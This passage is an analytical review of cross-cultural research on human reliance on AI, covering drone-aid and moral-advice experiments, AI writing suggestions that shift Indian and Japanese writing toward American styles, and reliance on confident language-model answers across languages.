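| Power distance: students (1 to 5) | 1.73 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| Uncertainty avoidance: Hofstede (0 to 100) | 46 | 69 | 85 |
| Uncertainty avoidance: students (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.55 | 3.92 |

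Students in Taiwan accepted the most unexplained routes, followed by those in the United States and then Turkey. The students' own power distance scores predict this order, but Hofstede's scores predict the most deference in Turkey. Individualism is a worse predictor, because Taiwanese and Turkish students scored almost the same on it but differed more than any other pair in the number of routes they accepted. Three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so a match in order could easily be a coincidence.

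More generally, data from three countries cannot separate the effects of three cultural dimensions. Suppose that reliance in each country equals a baseline plus a multiple of each of its scores for individualism, power distance and uncertainty avoidance. The baseline and the three multiples are four unknowns, but three countries give only three equations, so infinitely many combinations fit the data perfectly. Individualism could have a large effect in one combination and none in another.

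Comparing students within each country avoids this problem. Students who scored higher on individualism reported more general trust in automation, with correlations of 0.25 in the United States, 0.14 in Taiwan and 0.13 in Turkey, though only the American one was statistically significant. Taken at face value, this contradicts the claim that collectivists trust machines more. But the questionnaire normally measures this dimension with statements that favour putting the group first, and Chien and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the scores. If they did not, the correlations would mean that collectivists trusted automation more. The correlations also concern trust in smartphones and similar technology, not how often students followed a wrong suggestion.

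The American students studied information science, while the Taiwanese and Turkish students studied business. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences between the student populations that are unrelated to national culture, including differences in computer skills.

### Later research

*Trust in Automated Cars within Eastern and Western Societies* (Nawangsari, 2021), a thesis comparing Indonesia and the Netherlands, reviewed research on culture and trust in automation. Most studies compared countries using Hofstede's approach, and only two examined individuals' values. Results were inconsistent on whether collectivists or individualists trust automation more.

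Some AI research has used part of the drone experiment's design. For example, the study of managers by Cerar and colleagues compared reliance across countries but could not identify overreliance. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the full experiment with a language model, varying both the model's accuracy and the user's workload in several countries. The results could differ, partly because the students learned after every decision whether they had been right, which helped them judge when to follow the aid, while people who accept a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out.

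## Moral advice from AI: experiments in India, OECD countries and elsewhere

Moral questions rarely have a known correct answer, unlike the images in the drone game. A person deciding whether to gamble with some lives in order to save more has little to check a recommendation against, so attitudes to authority might matter more here than in spotting targets. For the same reason, researchers can seldom measure overreliance on moral advice. They can ask people how much they trust an AI adviser, record whether people act on its advice, and compare both with responses to a human adviser.

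### Drone operators in India and in OECD countries

In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) compared 302 people in India with 351 people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About three quarters of the OECD participants were in Europe and most of the rest were in North America. Participants operated a drone system in a simulation. Some had to rescue as many people as possible, while others had to defend against terrorists with as few deaths as possible. Some participants made each decision themselves after hearing from an expert, while others reviewed the expert's decisions and could overrule them.

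Each participant faced eight decisions, four with a human expert and four with an AI, and had 30 seconds for each. The three options involved a trade-off between the expected number of lives saved and the chance of saving anyone. As an invented example, an option with a 50% chance of saving ten people saves five on average. An option with a 90% chance of saving four saves only 3.6 on average, but is much less likely to save nobody. The expert recommended the option with the best average in half of the decisions and the safest option in the other half. Neither option is wrong, so the experiment measured reliance but not overreliance.

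Participants then rated each expert on a trust questionnaire, which normally runs from 0 to 7. Its items covered capacity (whether the expert is reliable and capable) and morality (whether it is sincere and ethical). Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how responsible various parties were for the outcome. The table shows the averages implied by Agrawal and colleagues' regressions, before adjustment for differences between the samples.

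| | India: AI | India: human | OECD: AI | OECD: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in capacity | 5.22 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.14 |
| Moral trust | 4.99 | 5.64 | 4.35 | 4.98 |
| Overall trust | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.32 | 5.09 |
| Expert's responsibility | 4.49 | 5.10 | 2.60 | 4.30 |
| Participant's own responsibility | 5.85 | 5.93 | 5.95 | 5.91 |

OECD participants rated the AI as more capable than the human expert by about half a point. Indian participants rated the human higher, by a quarter of a point on capacity and by 0.65 points on morality. The claim predicts the reverse, that the AI would do better against the human expert in India than in the OECD countries.

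Other research in India found more favorable attitudes toward AI. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which Indians who saw an image of the humanoid robot Pepper rated it higher on trust and expertise than Americans and Germans did. Most of the Indians whom Kapania and colleagues surveyed said they would accept AI decisions. But questions about AI alone cannot distinguish trust in AI from trust in experts generally. The Indian participants in the drone simulation trusted the AI a fair amount but trusted the human more. Power distance could produce this pattern, since people who respect authority may respect human officers and specialists more than AI.

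The moral trust ratings are too uncertain to support or contradict the claim. In the regression, Indian participants had 0.64 points more moral trust in the AI than OECD participants, which would support it, but Agrawal and colleagues write in their text that moral trust in both experts was lower in India. The OECD averages also don't match the overall score, since 5.66 and 4.35 average to about 5.0, not 5.32. One possible reason is that many OECD participants skipped the moral questions about the AI, perhaps because they thought that a machine cannot be sincere.

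These differences in trust barely showed in participants' behavior. The regressions imply that both samples followed the expert about 54% of the time, and that each followed the human and the AI about equally often. Between the first and last stages of the simulation, OECD participants became more likely to follow advice, by about 13 percentage points, while Indian participants did not.

The measure of reliance was also a blunt one. A participant who paid no attention to the expert and always chose the safest option would have agreed with it half the time, so a figure of 54% leaves little room for deference to anyone. (The text and the regression also disagree on whether OECD participants followed advice more often or less often in rescue missions. The regression has them following it 6 points less.)

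The samples differed most over responsibility. Indian participants held the AI much more responsible than OECD participants did. They also held its programmers (4.87 against 3.56) and its sellers (4.72 against 3.62) more responsible. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist society spread responsibility over everyone who contributed to an outcome, which might include artificial agents. Of the experiment's results, this one comes closest to the idea of AI as a member of the community.

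But the Indian participants did not assign themselves less responsibility, and holding an adviser responsible is different from granting it authority. Kapania and colleagues treated forgiving a system's mistakes as a sign of AI authority. Holding the AI, its programmer and its seller to account is nearly the opposite, unless participants meant their high ratings as credit for lives saved.

### What online recruitment did to the samples

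Agrawal and colleagues recruited the OECD participants through Prolific and the Indian participants through Mechanical Turk, two websites where people do surveys and other small tasks for pay. Any difference between the samples could therefore come from the websites, the places, or both.

The participants in the two samples also differed considerably. The Indian participants were 35 years old on average and the OECD participants 25. Only 24% of the Indians were women, compared with 58% of the OECD participants, and 81% of the Indians had studied mathematics, compared with 36%. The Indians also reported more affinity with technology. They were mostly technically trained men who work online, so their responses are weak evidence of how a farmer or a schoolteacher in India would respond to the same advice.

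Participants with more affinity for technology trusted both experts more, so such a sample might exaggerate Indian enthusiasm for AI. When Agrawal and colleagues controlled for age, gender, education and affinity with technology, the gap in trust in the AI's capacity grew from 0.44 to 0.62 points. These characteristics therefore do not explain why the Indian participants rated the AI as less capable. The explanation might be something the study did not record. For example, people who earn money on Mechanical Turk often label data for AI systems, and may have seen more of the errors these systems make.

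Participants in paid online samples may also answer carelessly. They had to pass an attention test and show that they understood the simulation, which would have removed some careless participants. Any who remained and clicked at random would have made the AI and the human look alike, but the Indian participants clearly distinguished between them on moral trust.

The researchers also did not measure how collectivist the participants were. Agrawal and colleagues describe India as more collectivist than Western countries in general, and this is true for most of those countries. But Greece, which is in both Europe and the OECD, scores lower than India on Hofstede's original individualism scale. The results are evidence against a simple prediction about India, but much weaker evidence about collectivism.

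### Trust and changed judgments in 12 countries

Later experiments distinguish two kinds of moral advice. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever does the most good overall, even if it harms someone. Deontological advice follows duties and prohibitions, such as a rule against killing one person to save five. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies by Myers and Everett with 2,604 participants. They found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice. People also trusted utilitarian advisers less than other advisers, and expected AI to be utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human.

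*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) extended this research to 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants again trusted human moral advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. But they still shifted their moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes what is apparently the same study and adds that people updated their judgments about as much after advice from AI as after advice from humans. Lower trust in AI therefore did not come with lower influence, which could not have been concluded without the comparison to human advice.

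These are results for the 12 countries together, and they leave open whether collectivism makes a difference. People in collectivist countries could have moved further after advice from AI, and people in individualist countries further after advice from humans, with the two cancelling out in the total. To find out, one would need a measure of influence for each country, such as

weight given to advice = (second judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

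Suppose someone rates an action 30 out of 100 for acceptability, an AI recommends 70, and the person then answers 40. They have moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's rating, so the weight they give its advice is 0.25. If they would give a human adviser the same weight, they are open to advice but give AI no special standing. The claim therefore implies that the weight given to AI minus the weight given to humans is larger in more collectivist countries. Comparing only the weights given to AI would not distinguish deference to AI from a general readiness to change one's mind.

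With only twelve countries, a correlation between individualism scores and this difference would have to reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study would probably miss a moderate relationship. The test is likely even weaker than this suggests, because neighbouring countries share much of their history. Claessens and two colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that comparisons between nations need extra controls for this reason. However, the study had about 575 participants per country, which is plenty for comparing more and less collectivist people within a country.

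### Why people follow an adviser they distrust

Good reasons might persuade people to follow an adviser they distrust. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this in three studies of everyday moral dilemmas. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI language models but found both equally persuasive. In the second, participants interacted with a real language model, and how far it persuaded them did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they thought it was.

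In the third study, the model gave good reasons for its recommendation, absurd reasons, or none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than giving none did, and absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to the model one answer at a time, using the rule of thumb "this advice seems good enough".

If people accept an AI's recommendation that comes without reasons, they are giving some weight to the fact that the AI made it, whatever they say about trusting it. But they also reject answers that look silly, so they do not treat the AI as a full authority. Rejecting silly answers would not protect them from answers that are wrong but plausible.

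Other researchers have also found that what people say about AI advice does not match how they respond to it. Across four studies, Wolff's doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advisers were. How helpful people found the advice predicted whether they revised an earlier decision. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, about half moved towards the utilitarian option after advice, whether it came from a robot or a human. Cadets with the robot adviser often denied that it had any moral standing, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

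The cadets' later answers suggest that some of these shifts had little to do with the adviser's authority. When the adviser made the opposite recommendation, to protect civilians, most of those who had shifted changed their minds again, often returning to their first answer. They seem to have responded to whichever consideration they had heard last, rather than deferring to either adviser.

Following AI moral advice may also be sensible. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave 187 people, including scholars and clergy, answers to dilemmas from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Participants rated answers from GPT-4, now an old model, about as useful as the columnist's, and 57% preferred the AI's answer when they had to choose. If an AI's advice is as good as an expert's, someone who gives both equal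 weight is not making an obvious mistake, and someone who distrusts the AI may be misjudging it.

### Religion and moral authority in the United States

These experiments inferred AI's authority from what people did. Zheng, Law and colleagues asked about it directly in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, using two surveys of Americans with 348 and 347 participants. Participants said how far they agreed that chatbots are "trusted authorities" for moral advice, how often they sought such advice from a chatbot, and how often they prayed and attended religious services.

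Americans who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, even though several religious leaders have urged people to keep machines out of moral questions. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33 in the two surveys, and the relationship held when Zheng and colleagues controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

Religious practice was thus associated with about a tenth of the variation in how often Americans ask AI for moral advice. In the international surveys of attitudes to AI, differences between countries accounted for roughly 5 to 8% of the variation. The outcomes differ, so the comparison is rough, but religious practice within the United States, a very individualist country, seems to matter about as much as nationality.

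Zheng and colleagues then estimated how much of the link between religion and AI advice was explained by other attitudes. A general habit of asking for moral advice, which they measured with 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, accounted for the largest share, about 72% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second. Seeing AI as a moral authority accounted for 21% and 23%. People who saw AI as an authority asked it for advice more often, regardless of how much they sought moral advice in general, but regular use may also lead people to see a chatbot as an authority.

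The result about moral authority is less secure than the one about advice-seeking. In the second survey, religious practice no longer significantly predicted belief in AI's moral authority once the researchers controlled for demographics and politics. The second survey also dropped the word "accurate" from the first survey's question about moral advice, so the two questions measured slightly different beliefs.

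The second survey also measured deference to authority in general, including parents, leaders and tradition. This deference seems mostly separate from seeing AI as an authority, which is evidence against explaining AI authority by respect for hierarchy. Religious participants scored much higher on deference. But with other attitudes controlled for, more deferential people did not ask AI for advice more often, and the correlation between deference and seeing AI as an authority was only 0.21 after controlling for religious practice.

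The tendency to see human qualities in AI, which is also part of religion-based explanations of East Asian attitudes to robots, had no clear effect of its own either. It was correlated with seeing AI as an authority, at 0.55. Perhaps people who think of AI as having a mind more readily believe it has moral knowledge. If so, a model that includes both attitudes would hide part of the effect of seeing human qualities in AI.

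It is unclear whether these surveys support the claim about collectivism. Religious congregations are close groups that bring duties, so regular churchgoers may be more collectivist than other Americans. The link between religious practice and AI advice was also stronger among people with better access to other sources of advice, which suggests people adding AI to an existing circle of advisers more than lonely people turning to it because they have nobody else. However, Zheng and colleagues did not measure collectivism, and people who consult everyone they know before deciding are not obviously deferring to any of them. The surveys also did not record what people did with the answers, so they don't show whether people followed the advice.

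### What questions about trust leave out

People who say they trust AI less than humans on moral questions can still change their minds as much in response to AI advice as to human advice. A survey that measured only trust would wrongly suggest that AI has less influence than a human adviser. Comparisons between countries can be misleading for the same reason. Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies in which average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. If people in both countries gave AI advice the same weight, this 33-point gap would not show who is more likely to follow a bad recommendation.

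Similar average levels of trust can hide cultural differences too. Everett and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Americans and Indians trusted AI about equally but for different reasons. Americans who felt that algorithms overlook what is distinctive about a person trusted them less, which is the mechanism Esade proposed for individualists.

Trust ratings may still predict who consults an AI in the first place. The experiments on moral advice put the advice in front of every participant, including those who would never have asked for it. Outside the laboratory, influence depends on two things:

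overall influence = share of people who ask × average weight they give to the answer

If 40% of people in one country and 20% in another would take a moral problem to a chatbot, and both groups give its answer a weight of 0.25, the average weight across the whole population is 0.10 in the first country and 0.05 in the second. AI would have twice the influence in the first country, even though an experiment measuring how much weight people give its advice would find no difference. The results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that belief in AI's authority is related mainly to whether people consult AI, since it predicted how often they asked.

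A warm attitude to AI in collectivist countries could therefore expose more people to its wrong answers without making anyone more likely to accept the ones they see. To separate the two effects, researchers could let half of the participants in each country choose whether to consult the AI, show its advice to the other half regardless, and record everyone's judgment before and after.

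## Accepting AI writing suggestions in India, Japan and the United States

An AI writing assistant can influence people who never asked for its advice, because its suggestions appear as they type. Researchers can then measure how much of the AI's wording is left in the finished text. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, did this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans from Prolific. (Agarwal is not the Agrawal of the drone simulation.)

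### How much AI text Indians and Americans kept

Each participant wrote four texts of at least 50 words in English. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans received suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, and the others wrote unaided. A suggestion of up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor. Participants pressed Tab to accept it or kept typing to ignore it.

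Agarwal and colleagues defined reliance as

reliance = characters in the final text that came from the AI ÷ all characters in the final text

A 300-character text with 120 characters from the AI has a reliance of 0.40. Words that the writer accepted but later deleted do not count, so this measure is stricter than the share of suggestions accepted.

| Average per text, with AI unless stated | Indians | Americans |
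|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Texts in which the writer changed or deleted an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Writing time without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Writing time with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

Indians relied on the AI more than Americans did, but the groups overlapped a lot. If one Indian and one American text were picked at random, the Indian one would show higher reliance about 64% of the time. The reported p-value (below 0.001) also overstates the evidence for the gap, because the test treated 260 texts by 65 people as independent. If each person's reliance were the same in all four texts, the p-value would be about 0.06.

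A follow-up study removes most of this doubt. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave 73 Indians and 76 Americans two of the earlier tasks each, again with GPT-4o. Reliance averaged 0.44 among Indians and 0.18 among Americans. That gap is too large to be explained by counting several texts from the same person.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Among Gao's participants who were not first shown information about the AI's values, Indians had a reliance of 0.51, about the same as in the earlier experiment, while Americans had 0.22, about half the earlier figure. Gao and colleagues had told participants that they were collecting personal stories and asked them to use their own words, which may have discouraged Americans more than Indians from relying on the AI. The Indians were also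 younger; 66% were under 35, compared with 29% of the Americans.

### Reasons for keeping a suggestion

People can keep AI text without treating the AI as an authority. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted suggestions because they agreed with the content, admired the polish, found accepting easier than composing, or wanted a starting point to modify. Some who admired the polish then credited the AI with expertise, which resembles treating it as an authority, but the other reasons do not. Counting the characters people retained does not show which of these reasons applied.

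Writing in a second language is probably the best explanation for the Indian figures that does not involve deference. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) studied 156 people who wrote short emails with an older language model. Non-native English speakers kept an average of 21 suggested words per email, and native speakers kept 14. The emails averaged about 46 words, so suggestions made up roughly 47% and 32% of the text. This 15-point gap, in a mostly European sample, is larger than the 11-point gap between Indians and Americans in the first experiment.

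Typing rhythm may also contribute. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 69% of the rejected suggestions vanished within half a second because the person kept typing, perhaps without reading them. Someone who pauses to search for an English phrase has time to read the suggestion and is more likely to need it, so they would accept more suggestions than a fluent typist even if they trusted the AI no more.

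The Indian participants seem to have known English well, though, since they used a website that operates in English and 85% of them had a degree. Agarwal and colleagues ran a grammar checker on the texts and found that AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries, though the drop was statistically significant only among Americans. This makes it unlikely that Indians kept suggestions mainly to correct their grammar. They may still have wanted help with phrasing, which a grammar checker does not detect. Neither experiment measured how well participants wrote English, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain between equally fluent people.

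### Whether poor suggestions could raise reliance

Agarwal and colleagues offer another explanation, that the suggestions suited Indians badly. The AI always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity it suggested. In this account, each suggestion helped Indians less, so they had to accept more of them to get the same benefit.

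Indians changed suggestions in more texts than Americans did, but the difference of 4.1 percentage points is within the range of chance. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 100 random resamples of the texts from each country. The percentages varied across resamples with standard deviations of 4.2 and 4.8 points, so the gap is only about 0.6 standard errors. The researchers reported a highly significant result because their t-test treated every resample as a new observation. Drawing 10,000 resamples instead of 100 would have made the t-value about ten times larger without adding any participants. Indians also accepted more suggestions, which gave them more opportunities to change one. In the follow-up, Indians and Americans modified suggestions at similar rates.

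The other evidence is that Indians gained less speed per accepted suggestion. Agarwal and colleagues calculated this by dividing each person's overall writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted, using only texts with seven or fewer accepted suggestions. The result depends on how fast people type and how many suggestions they accept, as well as how useful the suggestions are. For example, if two people each write 0.4 words per second with AI, but one accepts two suggestions and the other four, they score 0.2 and 0.1. Their scores would differ this way even if every suggestion saved both of them the same amount of time and the second person typed more slowly. Indians did write more slowly than Americans without AI. Indians with AI finished each text 99 seconds faster than Indians without it, and Americans 71 seconds faster, but the difference between these time savings was not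 statistically significant.

Poorly fitting suggestions should lead people to keep less of the AI's text rather than more. A person who is about to write "biryani" and sees "sushi" has a good reason to ignore the suggestion. Gao and colleagues found some support for this. They showed some participants a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as family, work and religion. Among those who saw it, people whose answers differed more from the AI's relied on it less. But the analysis combined Indians and Americans without controlling for country. If Indians answered more like GPT-4o, the result could simply reflect the difference in reliance between the two countries.

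In both countries, participants who saw the chart without a comparison to their own answers relied less on the AI. Reliance was 0.36 instead of 0.51 among Indians, and 0.11 instead of 0.22 among Americans. These groups had only about 20 people each, and a test across all four versions of the experiment found no significant difference in reliance (p = 0.13). If the effect is real, much of the Indians' reliance was fairly shallow, since one page about the AI's opinions reduced it by 30%.

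The remaining possibility is deference. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which non-Western users trusted AI more than Americans did, and they regard higher reliance as a cultural characteristic. They did not measure trust in their own experiment, but gave participants a short questionnaire on ten values. The Indians and Americans differed on eight, including conformity and tradition, but not significantly on self-direction. Self-direction, which means valuing independent thought and action, is the closest of the ten to the autonomy that individualists supposedly protect.

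The researchers used the questionnaire only to confirm that the two groups differed culturally. They did not report whether the Indians who most valued conformity also kept the most AI text.

### How the suggestions moved Indian writing towards American style

Accepting AI suggestions made Indian and American writing more similar. Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 when people wrote unaided and 0.54 when both groups had AI.

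A similarity score is symmetrical, so it cannot show which group's writing moved towards the other's. The researchers therefore also compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian writing. Indians had also kept more AI text, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers did not test whether the two shifts differed.

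AI suggestions also reduced a simple classifier's accuracy in identifying the writer's country, from 90.6% for unaided texts to 83.5% for those written with AI. For the leave requests, which contain few references to food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. The suggestions had therefore affected phrasing as well as subject matter.

The change is easiest to see in the descriptions. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who wrote with AI, described family gatherings, gifts and a time of happiness and warmth. A text on biryani written without AI described the Malabar style and its lemon pickle and date chutney, while one written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

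Accepting a generic description of Diwali is not overreliance in the sense of following a wrong signal in the drone game, because the description is not incorrect. But a question about someone's favourite food has a right answer, even if only that person knows it. No Indian chose sushi when writing unaided, while Indians writing with AI chose it in three texts. If those writers preferred another food, they accepted a false statement about themselves, but sushi may have been their real favourite. Different people wrote with and without AI, so the experiment cannot show what anyone would have written otherwise, and three texts are very few.

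Using Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian users, did little to prevent the shift. In *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025), texts that Indians wrote with its suggestions had an average similarity of 0.575 to unaided Indian writing, compared with 0.559 for texts written with GPT-4o. (The unaided and GPT-4o groups were the same size as in the earlier experiment, so they may be the same people.) When one participant chose Indian Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue.

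Newer models may have a similar slant. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave a cultural values survey to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and found that most models' default answers were closest to US values. An Indian and an American who each keep half of a model's text may therefore give up different amounts of their own style.

### Japanese and American emails to a boss

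A more recent experiment, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), avoided the second-language problem by having everyone write in their native language. The researchers analysed emails by 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees. Each wrote three emails to a boss, asking for a favour, disagreeing with a plan or refusing extra work. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they could press a button to get a complete AI draft and then edit it.

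One draft was in a direct, "low-context" style, and the other was in a "high-context" style, with more hints, apologies and polite forms. Without AI, Japanese participants wrote in a more high-context style than Americans, so Sakai and colleagues treated the high-context draft as the better cultural match for Japanese participants and the low-context draft as the better match for Americans. They measured reliance as the share of words in the final email that came from the draft.

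| Share of the final email that came from the draft | Japanese | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Draft that matched their country's style | 0.904 | 0.945 |
| Draft that did not match | 0.869 | 0.937 |

In both conditions the Japanese participants kept less AI text than the Americans, the reverse of what the claim about collectivism predicts. Their own words made up 10 to 13% of their emails, about twice the American share. But Sakai and colleagues only tested for differences between the two drafts within each group, not between countries. And because Japanese is written without spaces between words, a gap of a few percentage points could depend on how the researchers divided the text into words.

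The comparison is even less reliable because the analysis included only people who had asked for both drafts. They made up 96.6% of the Japanese participants but 64.0% of the Americans, so the analysis left out many of the Americans who were least willing to use AI. Including everyone reverses the ranking. If the excluded participants had used no AI, then AI would have written about 86% of the average Japanese email and 60% of the average American one. Some of them did use one draft, but even on generous assumptions this would raise the American figure only to about 69%.

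Several Americans who used neither draft said they wanted to express themselves authentically or doubted the quality of the AI's writing. One said that writing from their own feelings "feels more genuine". These comments fit better than any of the retention figures with the idea that individualists see AI as external to the self. Yet almost two thirds of the Americans asked for both drafts and barely changed them.

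The Japanese participants' readiness to press the button has explanations besides collectivism. In the analysed sample, 40% of them said they used AI writing tools very often, compared with 15% of the Americans. Participants may also have thought the researchers expected them to press it, and people who care more about meeting expectations would then do so more often, out of deference to the researchers rather than to the AI.

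### Cultural fit and the cost of offending a boss

Japanese participants kept significantly more of the draft that matched their style. Americans kept about the same amount of each draft, but they kept so much of both that a small preference would be hard to detect. When asked which draft felt more natural, 49% of Japanese participants chose the matching one and 19% chose the other. Among Americans, 30% chose the matching draft, 22% chose the other, and 40% found both equally natural.

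Sakai and colleagues suggest that a Japanese employee who sends a blunt refusal to a superior may cause offence, while an American who apologises too much risks very little. If so, respect for hierarchy led people to *correct* the AI, because they were deferring to the boss who would read the email. This is a counterexample to the assumption that power distance raises deference to AI.

Translation might also explain some of the extra editing. A model first wrote every low-context draft in response to an English prompt and every high-context draft in response to a Japanese one, so the draft that did not match a participant's style was also originally written in another language. Native speakers corrected unnatural expressions, which should have reduced this problem.

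With the mismatched draft, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers of high-context style per 100 words than in their unaided email, and Americans used 4.9 more. With the matching draft, neither group changed by more than about half a marker. Much of this is to be expected, since anyone who keeps 90% of a draft will end up close to its style, and the change will be greatest where the draft was furthest from their own. Still, Americans moved towards Japanese style as readily as Japanese participants moved towards American style. The Westernisation of the Indian texts was therefore probably due more to the model's defaults than to Indians being especially easy to influence.

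As with the Indian texts, keeping a draft is not in itself overreliance, but one draft unintentionally included a test for it. In the favour scenario, the participant needs leave from Thursday evening to attend a friend's wedding, but the low-context draft asks for leave from Wednesday, November 8th, to Friday, November 10th. Those dates appear nowhere in the scenario, and participants could have checked them against the description on the same screen. Sakai and colleagues do not report how many people corrected the dates, which would show more about overreliance than the share of words retained.

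### Why India and Japan need separate explanations

India and Japan have almost the same individualism score on Hofstede's original scale, about half that of the United States. But Indians kept more AI text than Americans in two experiments, while the Japanese participants who used the drafts kept slightly less. Because the two countries differed from the United States in opposite directions, attributing either result to collectivism would have led to a wrong prediction about the other.

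Too much else differed to conclude from this contrast that Indian and Japanese culture have opposite effects. The Indian participants wrote mostly about their own lives, in English, with short suggestions that appeared automatically. The Japanese participants wrote to a boss, in Japanese, and received a complete draft only if they asked for one. If the comparison includes everyone who could have asked for a draft, not just those who did, Japan ranks above the United States, as the claim predicts.

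Researchers could separate these explanations by having native Hindi speakers in India use the same autocomplete tool in Hindi and English, and Japanese people use it in Japanese and English. If writing in a second language is the main cause, both groups should rely on the tool more in English. If collectivism is the main cause, both groups should rely on it more than Americans do, even in their native languages. The suggestions would need to be equally good and sound equally confident in each language, since languages have different norms for expressing certainty.

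## Relying on confident AI answers in English, French, German and Japanese

Epistemic markers are phrases, such as "I think" and "it's definitely", that show how sure a speaker is. Strengtheners signal certainty, and weakeners, or hedges, signal doubt. English and French speakers mostly choose moderate phrases, German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners, and Japanese speakers hedge routinely. A Japanese "I think" may therefore express politeness more than doubt, so someone who follows an AI's hedged answer in Japanese may be interpreting it correctly.

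Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how language models use these markers and how people respond to them. They had GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models answer about 7,500 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages. They gave the models ten examples with markers to imitate. Three raters per language rated GPT-4o's markers as weak, moderate or strong. GPT-4o largely followed each language's habits. In Japanese, 59% of its markers were weak, compared with 4% in English and 9% in French. Strong markers made up 42% of its markers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

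### The same person in two languages

For the reliance experiment, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with 30 in each language. They saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to use the AI's response or look the answer up later. In each language, five of these openings had strong markers, 15 had moderate ones, five had weak ones, and five had none, such as "The answer is...".

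People relied on confident answers, meaning those with a strong marker, 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

Comparisons of Japanese and American participants ordinarily vary both the people and the language. Here the same people answered in both languages, so their upbringing, respect for experts and general trust in AI can't explain a difference in reliance between the two. Participants relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether the markers were weak, moderate or strong. They relied on confident answers less in German than in English, and about equally in French and English.

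Rathi and colleagues report that reliance rose in Japanese only for answers with a marker. This suggests that the difference has more to do with how people read the markers than with a shift in their values. If reading Japanese made people more deferential, they should also rely more on plain answers. Language skill could matter too, since even participants who reported advanced proficiency may misjudge how strong a phrase is in their weaker language.

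The experiment doesn't show whether personal values set how much someone relies on AI in both of their languages. Comparing the three groups' answers in English would help test this, but Rathi and colleagues report only the English average for everyone, 66%. If French speakers relied on confident answers about equally in both languages, their English figure was about 55%, and the German and Japanese speakers must have averaged about 72% in English. Japanese speakers relied less on confident answers in English than in Japanese, where their figure was 79%, so the German speakers' English figure must then have been roughly 66% or higher.

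So the speakers probably differed, as well as the languages. Collectivism explains the difference between speakers poorly, since German speakers were on the same side of it as Japanese speakers.

### Why hedges count for less in Japanese

Participants were significantly more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that a hedge carries less information where hedging is normal.

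GPT-4o's answers show why this can be sensible. It got about 23% of the Japanese questions wrong and hedged in 59% of its marked answers. Even if it had hedged every wrong answer, only about 39% of the hedged answers (23 ÷ 59) would have been wrong, so most would still have been worth following. In English it hedged so rarely that all of its hedged answers could have been wrong. The participants had presumably learned what hedges mean from other people, not GPT-4o, but the same reasoning applies to a colleague who often hedges out of politeness.

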